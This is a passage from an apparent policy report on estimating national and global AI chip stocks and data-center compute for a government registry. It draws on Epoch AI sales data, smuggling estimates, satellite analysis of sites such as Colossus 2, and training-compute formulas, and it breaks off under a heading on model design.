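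| H100-equivalents per chip | 1, 2.5 and 2.5 | Rated speeds on 8-bit numbers |

Removing networking, software and cloud services leaves $32.6 billion for chips.

| Model | Revenue | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $6.5 billion | 251,000 | 251,000 |
| B200 | $13.0 billion | 353,000 | 881,000 |
| B300 | $13.0 billion | 303,000 | 758,000 |
| Total | $32.6 billion | 907,000 | 1.89 million |

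Prices and product mix are the weakest inputs. Epoch's price ranges for 2025 are $22,000–30,000 for Hopper chips, $33,000–42,000 for the B200 and $38,000–49,000 for the B300. The next table shows how the estimate changes when only one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 907,000 | 1.89 million |
| All prices at the low end | 1,035,000 | 2.14 million |
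| All prices at the high end | 794,000 | 1.66 million |
| Hopper at 40% of revenue | 994,000 | 1.73 million |
| Hopper at 10% of revenue | 863,000 | 1.97 million |

For a given amount of spending, a larger share of Hopper chips means more chips but less compute, because Blackwell chips provide more compute per dollar. An official who knows only how many chips two companies bought could therefore misjudge which has more compute.

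Prices are hard to estimate because large customers get discounts and Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the chips alone. Other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, assemble most servers, so Nvidia receives only part of that premium. Epoch widens its price ranges to allow for this.

Some errors partly cancel when quarterly estimates are added together, such as when an analyst puts the Hopper share too high in one quarter and too low in the next. But if the assumed price of a whole chip generation is 10% too low, the estimated number of those chips is 11% too high in every quarter and in the total.

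The same calculation works for later quarters with updated prices and shares. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, through its quarter ending in July 2026.

### When to subtract old chips

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips. It puts a chip's likely life at three to six years, and its *AI Chip Sales* argues that sales have grown so fast that retirements barely affect the total.

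For now, adding up sales without subtracting retired chips overstates the stock only slightly, because old chips make up little of the total. Epoch finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that steady rate, chips more than *n* years old make up 1/2.5ⁿ of all the compute ever sold, which is 6.4% at three years and 2.6% at four. If growth slowed to a steady 30% a year, chips more than four years old would eventually make up 35%, and a total that ignored retirements would be far too high.

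A registry also has to record what happens to old chips. An owner that replaces its H100s may sell them to a smaller company instead of scrapping them. The national stock then stays the same, but the entries for the seller and the buyer both have to change.

### Epoch's estimates for each maker

Epoch's sales dataset covers six chip designers. The available evidence differs so much between them that Epoch uses several methods.

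| Designer | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Data-center revenue and reported prices | Average prices and the mix of models |
| Google | Payments to its supplier, Broadcom, and estimated production costs | Google's share of Broadcom's sales, and the price per chip |
| Amazon | Its own statement about one model | Little evidence on its other models |
| AMD | Its statement that AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024 | AMD reports AI chips and ordinary server processors together |
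| Huawei | Counts by outside analysts | Estimates for 2025 run from 200,000 chips to about 800,000 |
| Cambricon, of Beijing | Units sold, from its annual report | Sparse and inconsistent data on the chip's speed |

Epoch can test its largest estimate against a disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, not counting China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Its Blackwell count is about 15% too low, but its slightly high Hopper count partly offsets this, so the combined compute is only about 7% below what Huang's figures imply. That is a good result for a method that relies on press reports for its prices, although Huang's figures are rounded.

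Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and did not sell them until recently, so they had no market price. But Google buys the finished chips from Broadcom, which handles the detailed design and places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI products in 2025, and about 65% of that came from custom chips. After allowing for Broadcom's other customers, Epoch attributes roughly $12 billion to Google.

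Epoch estimates the price per chip by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts. A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500 if 60% of the price is profit. Epoch's median price estimate for Google's newest chip, the v7, is $12,000. One semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000, and at that price the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

TPUs have also become harder to assign to an owner, because Broadcom planned to start selling them to other companies, including Anthropic, in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined compute of 2 million H100s and twice the compute of the previous quarter's shipments.

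Epoch's worst known error was its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs. In the dataset's early documentation, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), Epoch's researchers estimated that two large data centers held 1.3 million of these chips. They assumed that this was about half of the total and settled on 2.5 million, with a range of 2 to 3 million. Amazon then announced that it had just over 1.4 million, well below that range. Epoch's estimate was about 1.8 times the true figure.

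If 1.5 Trainium2 chips count as one H100, the mistake added about 730,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total that Epoch published at the time. This was a small error in the total, but a registry that used the same figure for Amazon's entry would have made that entry badly wrong.

### How large the total is

Most of Epoch's 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The estimates cover chips that makers have delivered, some of which may still lack a building or a power connection. Epoch leaves out several smaller designers, including Meta, Microsoft and Intel, and thinks they together account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

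On 8 January 2026, Epoch AI announced that the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the combined power draw of the chips alone at over 10 GW. Servers, networks and buildings roughly double that.

A later version of the documentation puts the total through the end of 2025 at about 20 million, with more than 10 million sold in 2025. An official who cites the dataset should therefore record the version used. Extrapolating from 10 million sales in 2025 gives a stock of roughly 36 million at the end of September 2026, if sales have kept growing 2.5 times a year.

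### Checking sales against packaging and memory

The supply of inputs limits how many AI chips companies can sell. Two inputs have been especially scarce: high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Three companies make the memory, and TSMC does nearly all of the packaging.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* uses these limits to check the sales estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. It counts back from each company's chip sales to when the parts were used, which is about eight weeks earlier for packaging and memory. It then multiplies the number of chips by the parts in each, allows for defects and unsold stock, and compares the result with estimates of what the suppliers could produce. For 2025, Epoch AI puts the chance that the four companies' estimated needs exceeded total supply at about 0% for packaging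 and 5% for memory.

The check is only partly independent, because the supply figures come from other sources but the demand figures start from the same chip sales that Epoch wants to test. It is also much better at catching an overestimate than an underestimate. If suppliers could package 10 million chips in a year, a sales-based estimate of 8 million would pass the check even if the true number were 9.5 million. Epoch puts any unexplained supply in an "Other" category, together with parts that went to designers outside the dataset, parts in storage and its own modelling errors.

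Packaging data might be more useful for checking one company at a time. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. You et al. thought this looked too low because they estimated that Amazon had received about 2 million. Epoch now estimates 1.1 million, so the packaging forecast was closer.

### From chips to owners

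Total sales don't show who has the chips, so Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among customers in its ownership dataset. Nvidia has told investors several times that about half of its data-center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Epoch starts with that figure, splits the half among those companies using analysts' estimates, and then checks the result against what each company spent on buildings and equipment.

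For example, analysts attributed about 11% of Nvidia's 2024 data-center revenue to Meta. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending, even though Meta was expanding quickly to build AI. Epoch considered this unlikely and raised the share to about 13%. Its other estimates for 2025 are 21% for Microsoft, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7–8% for Oracle. In the quarter used in the worked example, Microsoft's share would be about 400,000 H100-equivalents, or slightly more if it paid less per chip than other customers.

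Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That is more than their share of Nvidia's sales, largely because Google and Amazon also have their own chips. An agency that got good answers from these five companies would cover most of the world's AI compute, including what they keep abroad.

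Estimates of who bought many of the remaining chips are guesswork. Even for Oracle, only one research firm has estimated how many Nvidia chips the company bought in 2024. Epoch's figures for AMD's customers in 2025 are mostly extrapolations from 2024.

Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, so the company that pays Nvidia often isn't the one that will own the chips. Epoch assumes that Nvidia's statements about its largest customers include these indirect sales. The assumption is reasonable, since the figures are supposed to show investors how much Nvidia depends on those customers, but Nvidia hasn't explicitly confirmed it.

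Because chips can be leased, the companies that own them are often not the ones using them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) warns that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use, and Epoch estimates use in a separate dataset. Epoch notes that Meta rents chips from Google and from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, and that Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and passes it on to its own customers. Nvidia also rents back some of the chips it has sold.

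Epoch AI calculates how many chips smaller owners hold by subtracting the named companies' chips from total sales, so any error in the named companies' figures also affects the figure for smaller owners. In April 2026 Epoch found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which had inflated both the smaller owners' figure and the world total in its ownership dataset by about a million H100-equivalents.

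For early warning, officials most need to break down by owner the 29% of compute outside the five largest companies. This share comes to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for more than 190 clusters of 30,000 H100s. It includes some well-documented owners, such as xAI, but also every company that no analyst follows.

### Chips smuggled to China

Sales records can also put a chip in the wrong country. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and to get around this, smugglers have bought them through companies in other countries. A registry that assigned every chip to its first buyer's country would overstate the compute in places such as Malaysia and understate it in China.

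Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's. Epoch combined two estimates, one based on chips that left legitimate supply chains and the other on sales inside China.

To estimate diversion, Epoch collected indictments and press investigations. The cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, but two of them account for almost 90%. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent servers on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it inventoried the company's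 sites. Courts haven't ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

Epoch reduces the total to allow for this, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of the diverted compute, with a median of 25%. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total is 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, but 1.5 million at 10% and only 188,000 at 80%. Epoch based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and there is little evidence on whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate.

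The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers, most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling.

| Epoch's estimate, through 2025 | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
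| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined interval is narrower than either of the other two because Epoch averages the two sets of simulated results. The narrowing is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two sets are unrelated. Five cases appear in both sets of evidence, though they involve only about 9,000 chips. A larger overlap is possible between the Supermicro case and the Financial Times's report of $1 billion in smuggled chips, which Epoch uses as evidence of resale. The low end of 290,000 may therefore be too high.

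Earlier estimates were lower. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips that year, or possibly a few thousand (CNAS 2023). For 2024 its researchers estimated about 140,000 chips, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Some of their evidence came from 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they called the data patchy and probably unreliable (CNAS 2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

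The agreement between these three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the think tank's figure for 2024, and Epoch modelled its resale estimate on the think tank's method.

Trade statistics may also show signs of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but countries' trade figures often disagree for other reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

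### What officials could add to public sales data

A government can already publish useful statistics from shipments without requiring anyone to answer a survey. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimates data centers' electricity use this way. It works out how many servers are in service from what makers ship, then multiplies by the power each one draws and an allowance for cooling. Smith and colleagues' projection for 2030 continues this work. A compute estimate can use the same shipment records but needs the speed of each chip instead of its power draw.

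Officials also need the US share of the chips to set an upper limit on what a US registry should contain. Epoch estimates from customs records and domestic production figures that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Applying the US share to the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 gives about 14 million. If the world total could be off by a factor of 1.5 either way, the US total is between about 10 and 22 million, before allowing for errors in the 72%. Officials can compare this range with the total for the sites they have listed.

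Customs records could narrow the range. Federal Reserve staff already track AI-related imports monthly (Federal Reserve, 2026). Published trade figures can reveal large changes quickly. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the amount a year earlier. But "computer systems" includes ordinary servers, and the statistics don't show which chips the systems contain. A chip may also cross several borders before it reaches a finished server, so adding up every country's imports would count some chips more than once.

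The customs service has more detail than it publishes, because importers file a declaration for each shipment, usually naming the importer and describing the goods. If the law allows the service to share the declarations, registry staff could look for shipments whose value and description match AI servers and add the importers to the list of companies to contact. A declaration might name a distributor instead of the final owner, but officials could still ask the distributor about the servers.

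C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found diverted chips by searching six months of government records and trade data. It counted only chips named explicitly in the documents and warned that the true number was almost certainly higher. A customs service with the full declarations could search much more thoroughly.

Voluntary sales reports would help even more, since a government would need them from only a few companies. If Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Amazon each reported their quarterly deliveries of each chip model by country, officials wouldn't have to guess at prices or product mix for most of the world's supply. Huang's and Amazon's announcements show that companies will sometimes disclose such numbers, and one sentence in Amazon's corrected an error of 80%.

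The request would have to define its terms, because both announcements were ambiguous. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell processors because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. Amazon said its chips had "landed", which could mean that they were running or only that they had arrived. A short form could ask for the number of complete chips delivered to the customer by the last day of the quarter.

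Server makers would also be worth asking, because they deliver finished machines and often have the street address that a chip maker lacks. A delivery of several thousand AI servers to an unfamiliar address is a good reason to add a site to the list. Server makers usually won't know which models a customer trains on the machines, or whether the customer later moves them.

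## Measuring a data center from outside

Analysts need only an address to start measuring a data center without its operator's help. AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and at most large sites the cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts can estimate a site's power from that equipment, and the number of chips from the power. Epoch AI maintains a public database built this way. Its entry for Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, illustrates each step. The chips there belong to SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that used to be Elon Musk's company xAI.

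### Finding the site

Analysts seldom find a data center by searching satellite images of a whole country. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst warns that many of the buildings look too ordinary to identify unless someone already knows where they are.

Epoch AI's researchers begin with company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, according to its *Methodology*. A New York Times article alerted them to Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park, they also found Amazon and Microsoft sites. For Colossus 2, their sources included a Wall Street Journal profile and a Memphis utility notice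 about the company's power requests.

Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 meters, which is enough to see land clearing and new roofs. Identifying equipment requires a resolution of about 50 centimeters, and counting the fans on a small cooling unit requires 30 centimeters or better. Recent images of that quality cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each. A registry office could watch every site on its list with the free images and buy detailed ones only for sites where something has changed.

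| Feature | Appearance from above | What it helps to estimate | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling units | Boxes or towers with fans on top | IT power | Confusing two types of unit |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans, beside the building | Peak power | Assuming that they could run the whole site |
| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | Power generated on site | Missing a plant that stands elsewhere |
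| Substation | Gray lot with transformers and power lines | Power from the grid | Counting one that serves the neighbors |

Backup generators are especially useful because analysts can check them against air permits. But Epoch has found that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak power demand. Substations can be hard to spot in China and the United Arab Emirates, where they are often indoors. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

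### Colossus 2 from cleared land to 946 MW

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives a dated record of the construction.

| Date | What the images showed | Epoch's IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Land clearing beside an existing building | 0 | 0 |
| 8 September 2025 | 121 cooling units, enough for 200 MW; turbines not fully connected | not given | not given |
| 19 October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | 239 MW | 278,000 |
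| 13 January 2026 | An array of large cooling fans nearly complete, two more begun | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| 6 April 2026 | First array running, second about half built | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| 15 June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW; third building half roofed | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

The power figures draw on both the images and a prospectus that SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public. The prospectus described a first cluster at the site of about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power", and a second of 110,000 GB300 processors with 220 MW. A further phase would add at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 MW. Epoch takes "compute power" to mean the power of the AI servers and adds 14% for other computing equipment, which raises the total for the three phases from 830 MW to 946 MW.

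The June figure is therefore partly a company's plan. Epoch concluded that SpaceX had carried out the plan, based on the site having enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW. Those capacities make the plan plausible, but they don't show that every chip had arrived. An official who relied only on cooling capacity would record 850 MW, about 10% less than the June figure.

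The prospectus is also ambiguous, because Nvidia uses "GB200" for a unit containing two B200 chips, while people in the industry often use it for a single chip. If SpaceX meant the two-chip unit, the first cluster would have 220,000 B200s sharing 210 MW. That is less than 1 kW each, which is too little to run the chip at its rated power, let alone the rest of the server. So the prospectus almost certainly counts single chips.

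### From cooling equipment to power

Without a filing like SpaceX's, an analyst has to estimate the power from the cooling equipment:

*IT power = number of cooling units × capacity of each ÷ cooling overhead*

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. To estimate a cooling unit's capacity, Epoch compared the specifications of hundreds of products and worked out how capacity varies with the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. For example, the 121 units at Colossus 2 in September 2025 could support about 1.65 MW each.

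Epoch's estimate for a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, can be checked against a permit for the site. Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a total capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

The method gives badly wrong estimates when the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, which also have large fans. They estimated 1.5 GW, which they realized was unrealistic for a building of that size.

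### From power to chips

The next step divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network:

*chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)*

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside an AI server. The IT overhead, the 14% that Epoch added above, covers the remaining computing equipment.

For Colossus 2, the prospectus can supply the first two terms in the brackets. Dividing 210 MW by 110,000 chips gives 1.91 kW per chip, including its share of the server, and multiplying by 1.14 gives 2.18 kW. The site's 946 MW would then support about 435,000 B200s. Each has about 2.53 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so the total is 1.10 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's entry has similar figures, 440,000 chips and 1.11 million H100-equivalents, but the agreement doesn't confirm either estimate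 because both depend on the same prospectus.

For most sites, the analyst doesn't know which chips are inside. The next table shows estimates for a 946 MW site under five different assumptions about the chip. The power per B200 is from the calculation above. The H100 figures are from Epoch AI's entry for the company's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, and the rest are calculated from entries in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

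| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips in 946 MW | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.56 kW | 607,000 | 0.46 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.39 kW | 681,000 | 0.68 million |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.21 kW | 428,000 | 1.08 million |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.18 kW | 435,000 | 1.10 million |
| Google TPU v7 | 1.67 kW | 566,000 | 1.32 million |

The highest estimate in the table is almost three times the lowest, but an analyst who knows the owner and the opening date can usually rule out most of the rows. Epoch looks up which chips the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. It would assume B200s at a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two TPU generations at a Google site from early 2026. For a new SpaceXAI site, only the two newer Nvidia chips are likely, and their estimates are nearly the same.

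The type of chip is much less certain in China, where one company may use several kinds. On 6 November 2026, Epoch cut its estimate for Huawei's data center in Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, although its power estimate fell by only 2 MW, to 197 MW. Epoch had assumed all the chips were Ascend 910Cs. It now lists four kinds, including 83,600 H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

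The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that it can match the H100 at some inference work because it moves data to and from memory quickly. The lower figure for Wuhu is therefore a better guide to the training runs the site could handle than to the number of users it could serve.

### How close the estimates come

Epoch thinks an IT power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 946 MW, that range is 676 to 1,324 MW, or 0.78 to 1.54 million H100-equivalents if the chips are B200s.

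Other tests of the cooling model look better. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. But Epoch had adjusted the model using some of the same figures, so the errors at new sites are likely to be larger. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's estimate.

Using several sources reduces the risk of a large mistake. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Epoch had six figures for total power per building, some from company reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. In Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists' analyst noticed that a new substation at Colossus 1 was about the same size as a nearby one that the utility had listed at 150 MW, and inferred that it could supply the same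 amount. This inference depended on the utility having published the nearby substation's capacity. A utility announcement that the site would receive another 150 MW supported the estimate.

The best-known public test came in January 2026, when Musk said Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt-scale AI training cluster and would reach 1.5 GW by April, as Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reported. Epoch responded that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, too little for the advertised 550,000 chips even in winter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. SpaceX's prospectus supports Epoch, since it lists two clusters with 220,000 chips in total and describes the next 220,000 as an expansion. Epoch now expects the site to reach 1.5 GW of IT power in February 2027. The prospectus is better evidence of how many chips there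 are than of when they began operating, because Epoch itself matched the clusters to the images.

Satellite images can also correct a company's account of its construction. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that builders hadn't finished the foundations, and in August part of the building still had no steel. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". But it had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and it later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

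Epoch AI's forecasts have been less accurate than its estimates of existing sites. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of total power in February 2026 and that Abilene would do so in July. Epoch later estimated that Colossus 2 passed that mark between April and June, and Abilene around 1 November.

Entries can also be out of date. Epoch's database still listed Abilene at 421 MW for almost seven weeks after Oracle's September statement about the campus. The latest detailed image in the Colossus 2 entry is from June. An official who relied on the database for early warning could learn of 200 MW of new capacity, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene, several weeks late.

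### How much of the world's compute the datasets cover

Epoch's database began in November 2025 with 13 large US sites, which held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By 16 September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its estimate for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the total stock of chips is estimated from sales.

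Two other datasets show what an official would get with less use of satellite images.

| Dataset | Size | Main evidence | Stated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's data center database | 96 sites, 15.1 GW of IT power, late November 2026 | Images, permits and company statements | 46% of the world's AI compute |
| Harvard-led study | 403 US sites, about 16 GW of total power, 2024–25 | A vendor's records, checked against images | 56–82% of electricity used by the largest US data centers |
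| Supercomputer dataset | 470 systems in the analysis, up to March 2025 | Company announcements and existing lists | 10–20% of the world's AI compute |

Readers can compare the percentages for the first and third datasets, allowing for their different dates. The Harvard-led study covers all large computing sites and cannot separate AI from other work, so it does not measure the same thing.

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Harvard-led team checked the vendor's sites. They placed each address on a map of building outlines, measured the floor area and then examined an image of the site. The team dropped the 272 sites it couldn't confirm, in some cases because the address led to the wrong building on a campus or because the site was too new for the available maps and images.

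The vendor supplied the power capacity for 397 of the remaining 403 sites, and the team estimated the other six from floor area, climate and grid region. In one test, this method was off by an average of 8 MW, when the average site had about 40 MW. The method is of limited use for a compute registry because newer AI buildings can use far more power per square meter than older cloud buildings.

The study's electricity total also depends heavily on how much of their capacity the sites use. Guidi and colleagues tried shares from 48% to 70% and got between 68 and 99 TWh a year for the same 403 buildings. Their agreement with the vendor forbids them to publish the locations, so a government wanting to add these sites to a registry would have to get the records from the vendor.

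The supercomputer dataset has low coverage mainly because companies choose which systems to announce. Its compilers searched the web for systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. They estimate they found 20–37% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, since Google used them internally and seldom publicized where they were. Satellite images reduce this bias, because Google's cooling towers are visible even if the company announces nothing.

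### What outside observers miss

Small sites are the largest known gap. Epoch AI generally includes a US site only if its planned IT power is at least about 100 MW, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. It also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. The 70 MW Ohio campus described earlier would not qualify, although it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. A 99 MW site filled with B200s could do so in less than a month.

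A lower threshold would mean checking many more buildings. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) lists 2,132 US data centers of all sizes, more than five times as many as the Harvard-led study confirmed. Smaller ones may occupy part of an office block or share a building with other tenants, in which case an observer can infer little about any one tenant's chips from the cooling equipment.

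Some large sites are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover that design. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space, but the existing buildings may remain in use for years.

Companies can also put AI chips into existing buildings, where images would show no land clearing or new roof. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory. Work there started in April 2024, and 100,000 H100s were running by early September, according to Epoch AI. A registry that checked its images twice a year could have missed the whole conversion. Officials should therefore look for new cooling equipment and power lines at old industrial buildings, especially after a utility reports an unusual request.

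The opposite mistake is to count chips in a building that doesn't have them yet. *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, by the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that a data center may be ready before its chips are. In January 2026, Colossus 2 had cooling for about 350 MW, while Epoch's current entry lists only 239 MW of working IT equipment. An official who estimated the number of chips from the cooling capacity would have overstated the site's compute by nearly half. Giving connected sites and installed chips separate statuses, as suggested earlier, would prevent this mistake.

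Permits and utility records may miss power that a company generates for itself. Colossus 2 gets its electricity from gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Cleanview estimated that satellite images from mid-May 2026 showed 59 turbines, with about 1.3 GW of capacity. Mississippi had issued a permit in March for 41 permanent generators with about 1.2 GW, but the company hadn't installed any of them. The turbines in the images were temporary units, and the state treats mobile ones as exempt from permits. An official who had only the permit would have got the total almost right, but only by coincidence, because the permit covered different equipment.

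An earlier gap between permits and equipment appeared at Colossus 1, where aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 turbines when the company had permits for 15. Mobile turbines may become more common, since SpaceX plans to spend $2 billion on them over three years, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. Officials can directly count the turbines that power these sites if they also look beyond the data center's own land.

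Data centers are even harder to measure in countries that publish few documents. Outside the United States, Epoch often has no permit to check against an image, so it learns less about planned buildings and has to guess more about the chips. The Chinese announcements used for the supercomputer dataset often gave a system's speed without the number format, which can change the figure several-fold. Some gave one total for several campuses. China also stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022.

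### What the chips are doing

Satellite images show a site's capacity but not what its chips are doing. An image can show how many cooling fans a site has, but not how fast they are turning, and a finished data center looks much the same from month to month. Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its database use 60–80% of their power capacity on average.

A change of user may leave no visible trace. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1's compute. The buildings and the chips' owner stayed the same, but the developer that a regulator would need to contact about a training run changed. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, and images can't show how they divide the chips.

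Thermal images might help a registry find buildings that are finished but empty. HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026, can detect heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists suggests that roofs, cooling units and substations could give off detectable heat when a site is operating. The images are unlikely to show whether a site is being used for training or inference, because both heat the building.

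## Estimating the size of a training run

The number of chips at a site limits the size of the training runs that can be done there. Analysts estimate the size of an actual run from either the hardware used or the design of the finished model. The two methods require different information, so an official who lacks the information for one may still be able to use the other.

### From chips and time

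The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

*training compute = chips × peak speed of each × utilization × time in seconds*

A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 40% utilization it runs at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. It passes 10²⁵ FLOP in about 3 days. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

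Some developers publish the chip-hours a run took, which is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of an unnamed image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100s, an older chip with a peak of about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At an assumed utilization of 50%, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP.

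Utilization is the hardest of the four numbers for an outsider to find. In an analysis of training costs, Epoch AI assumed 15–35% for initial training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains the model on its own scored attempts at tasks. The cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days at 50% utilization, but would need 77 days at 15%.

Peak speed also depends on the number format. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and the Commission counts operations the same way in every format. An analyst who wrongly assumes 16-bit training could therefore estimate about half the true figure.

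### From the model's design

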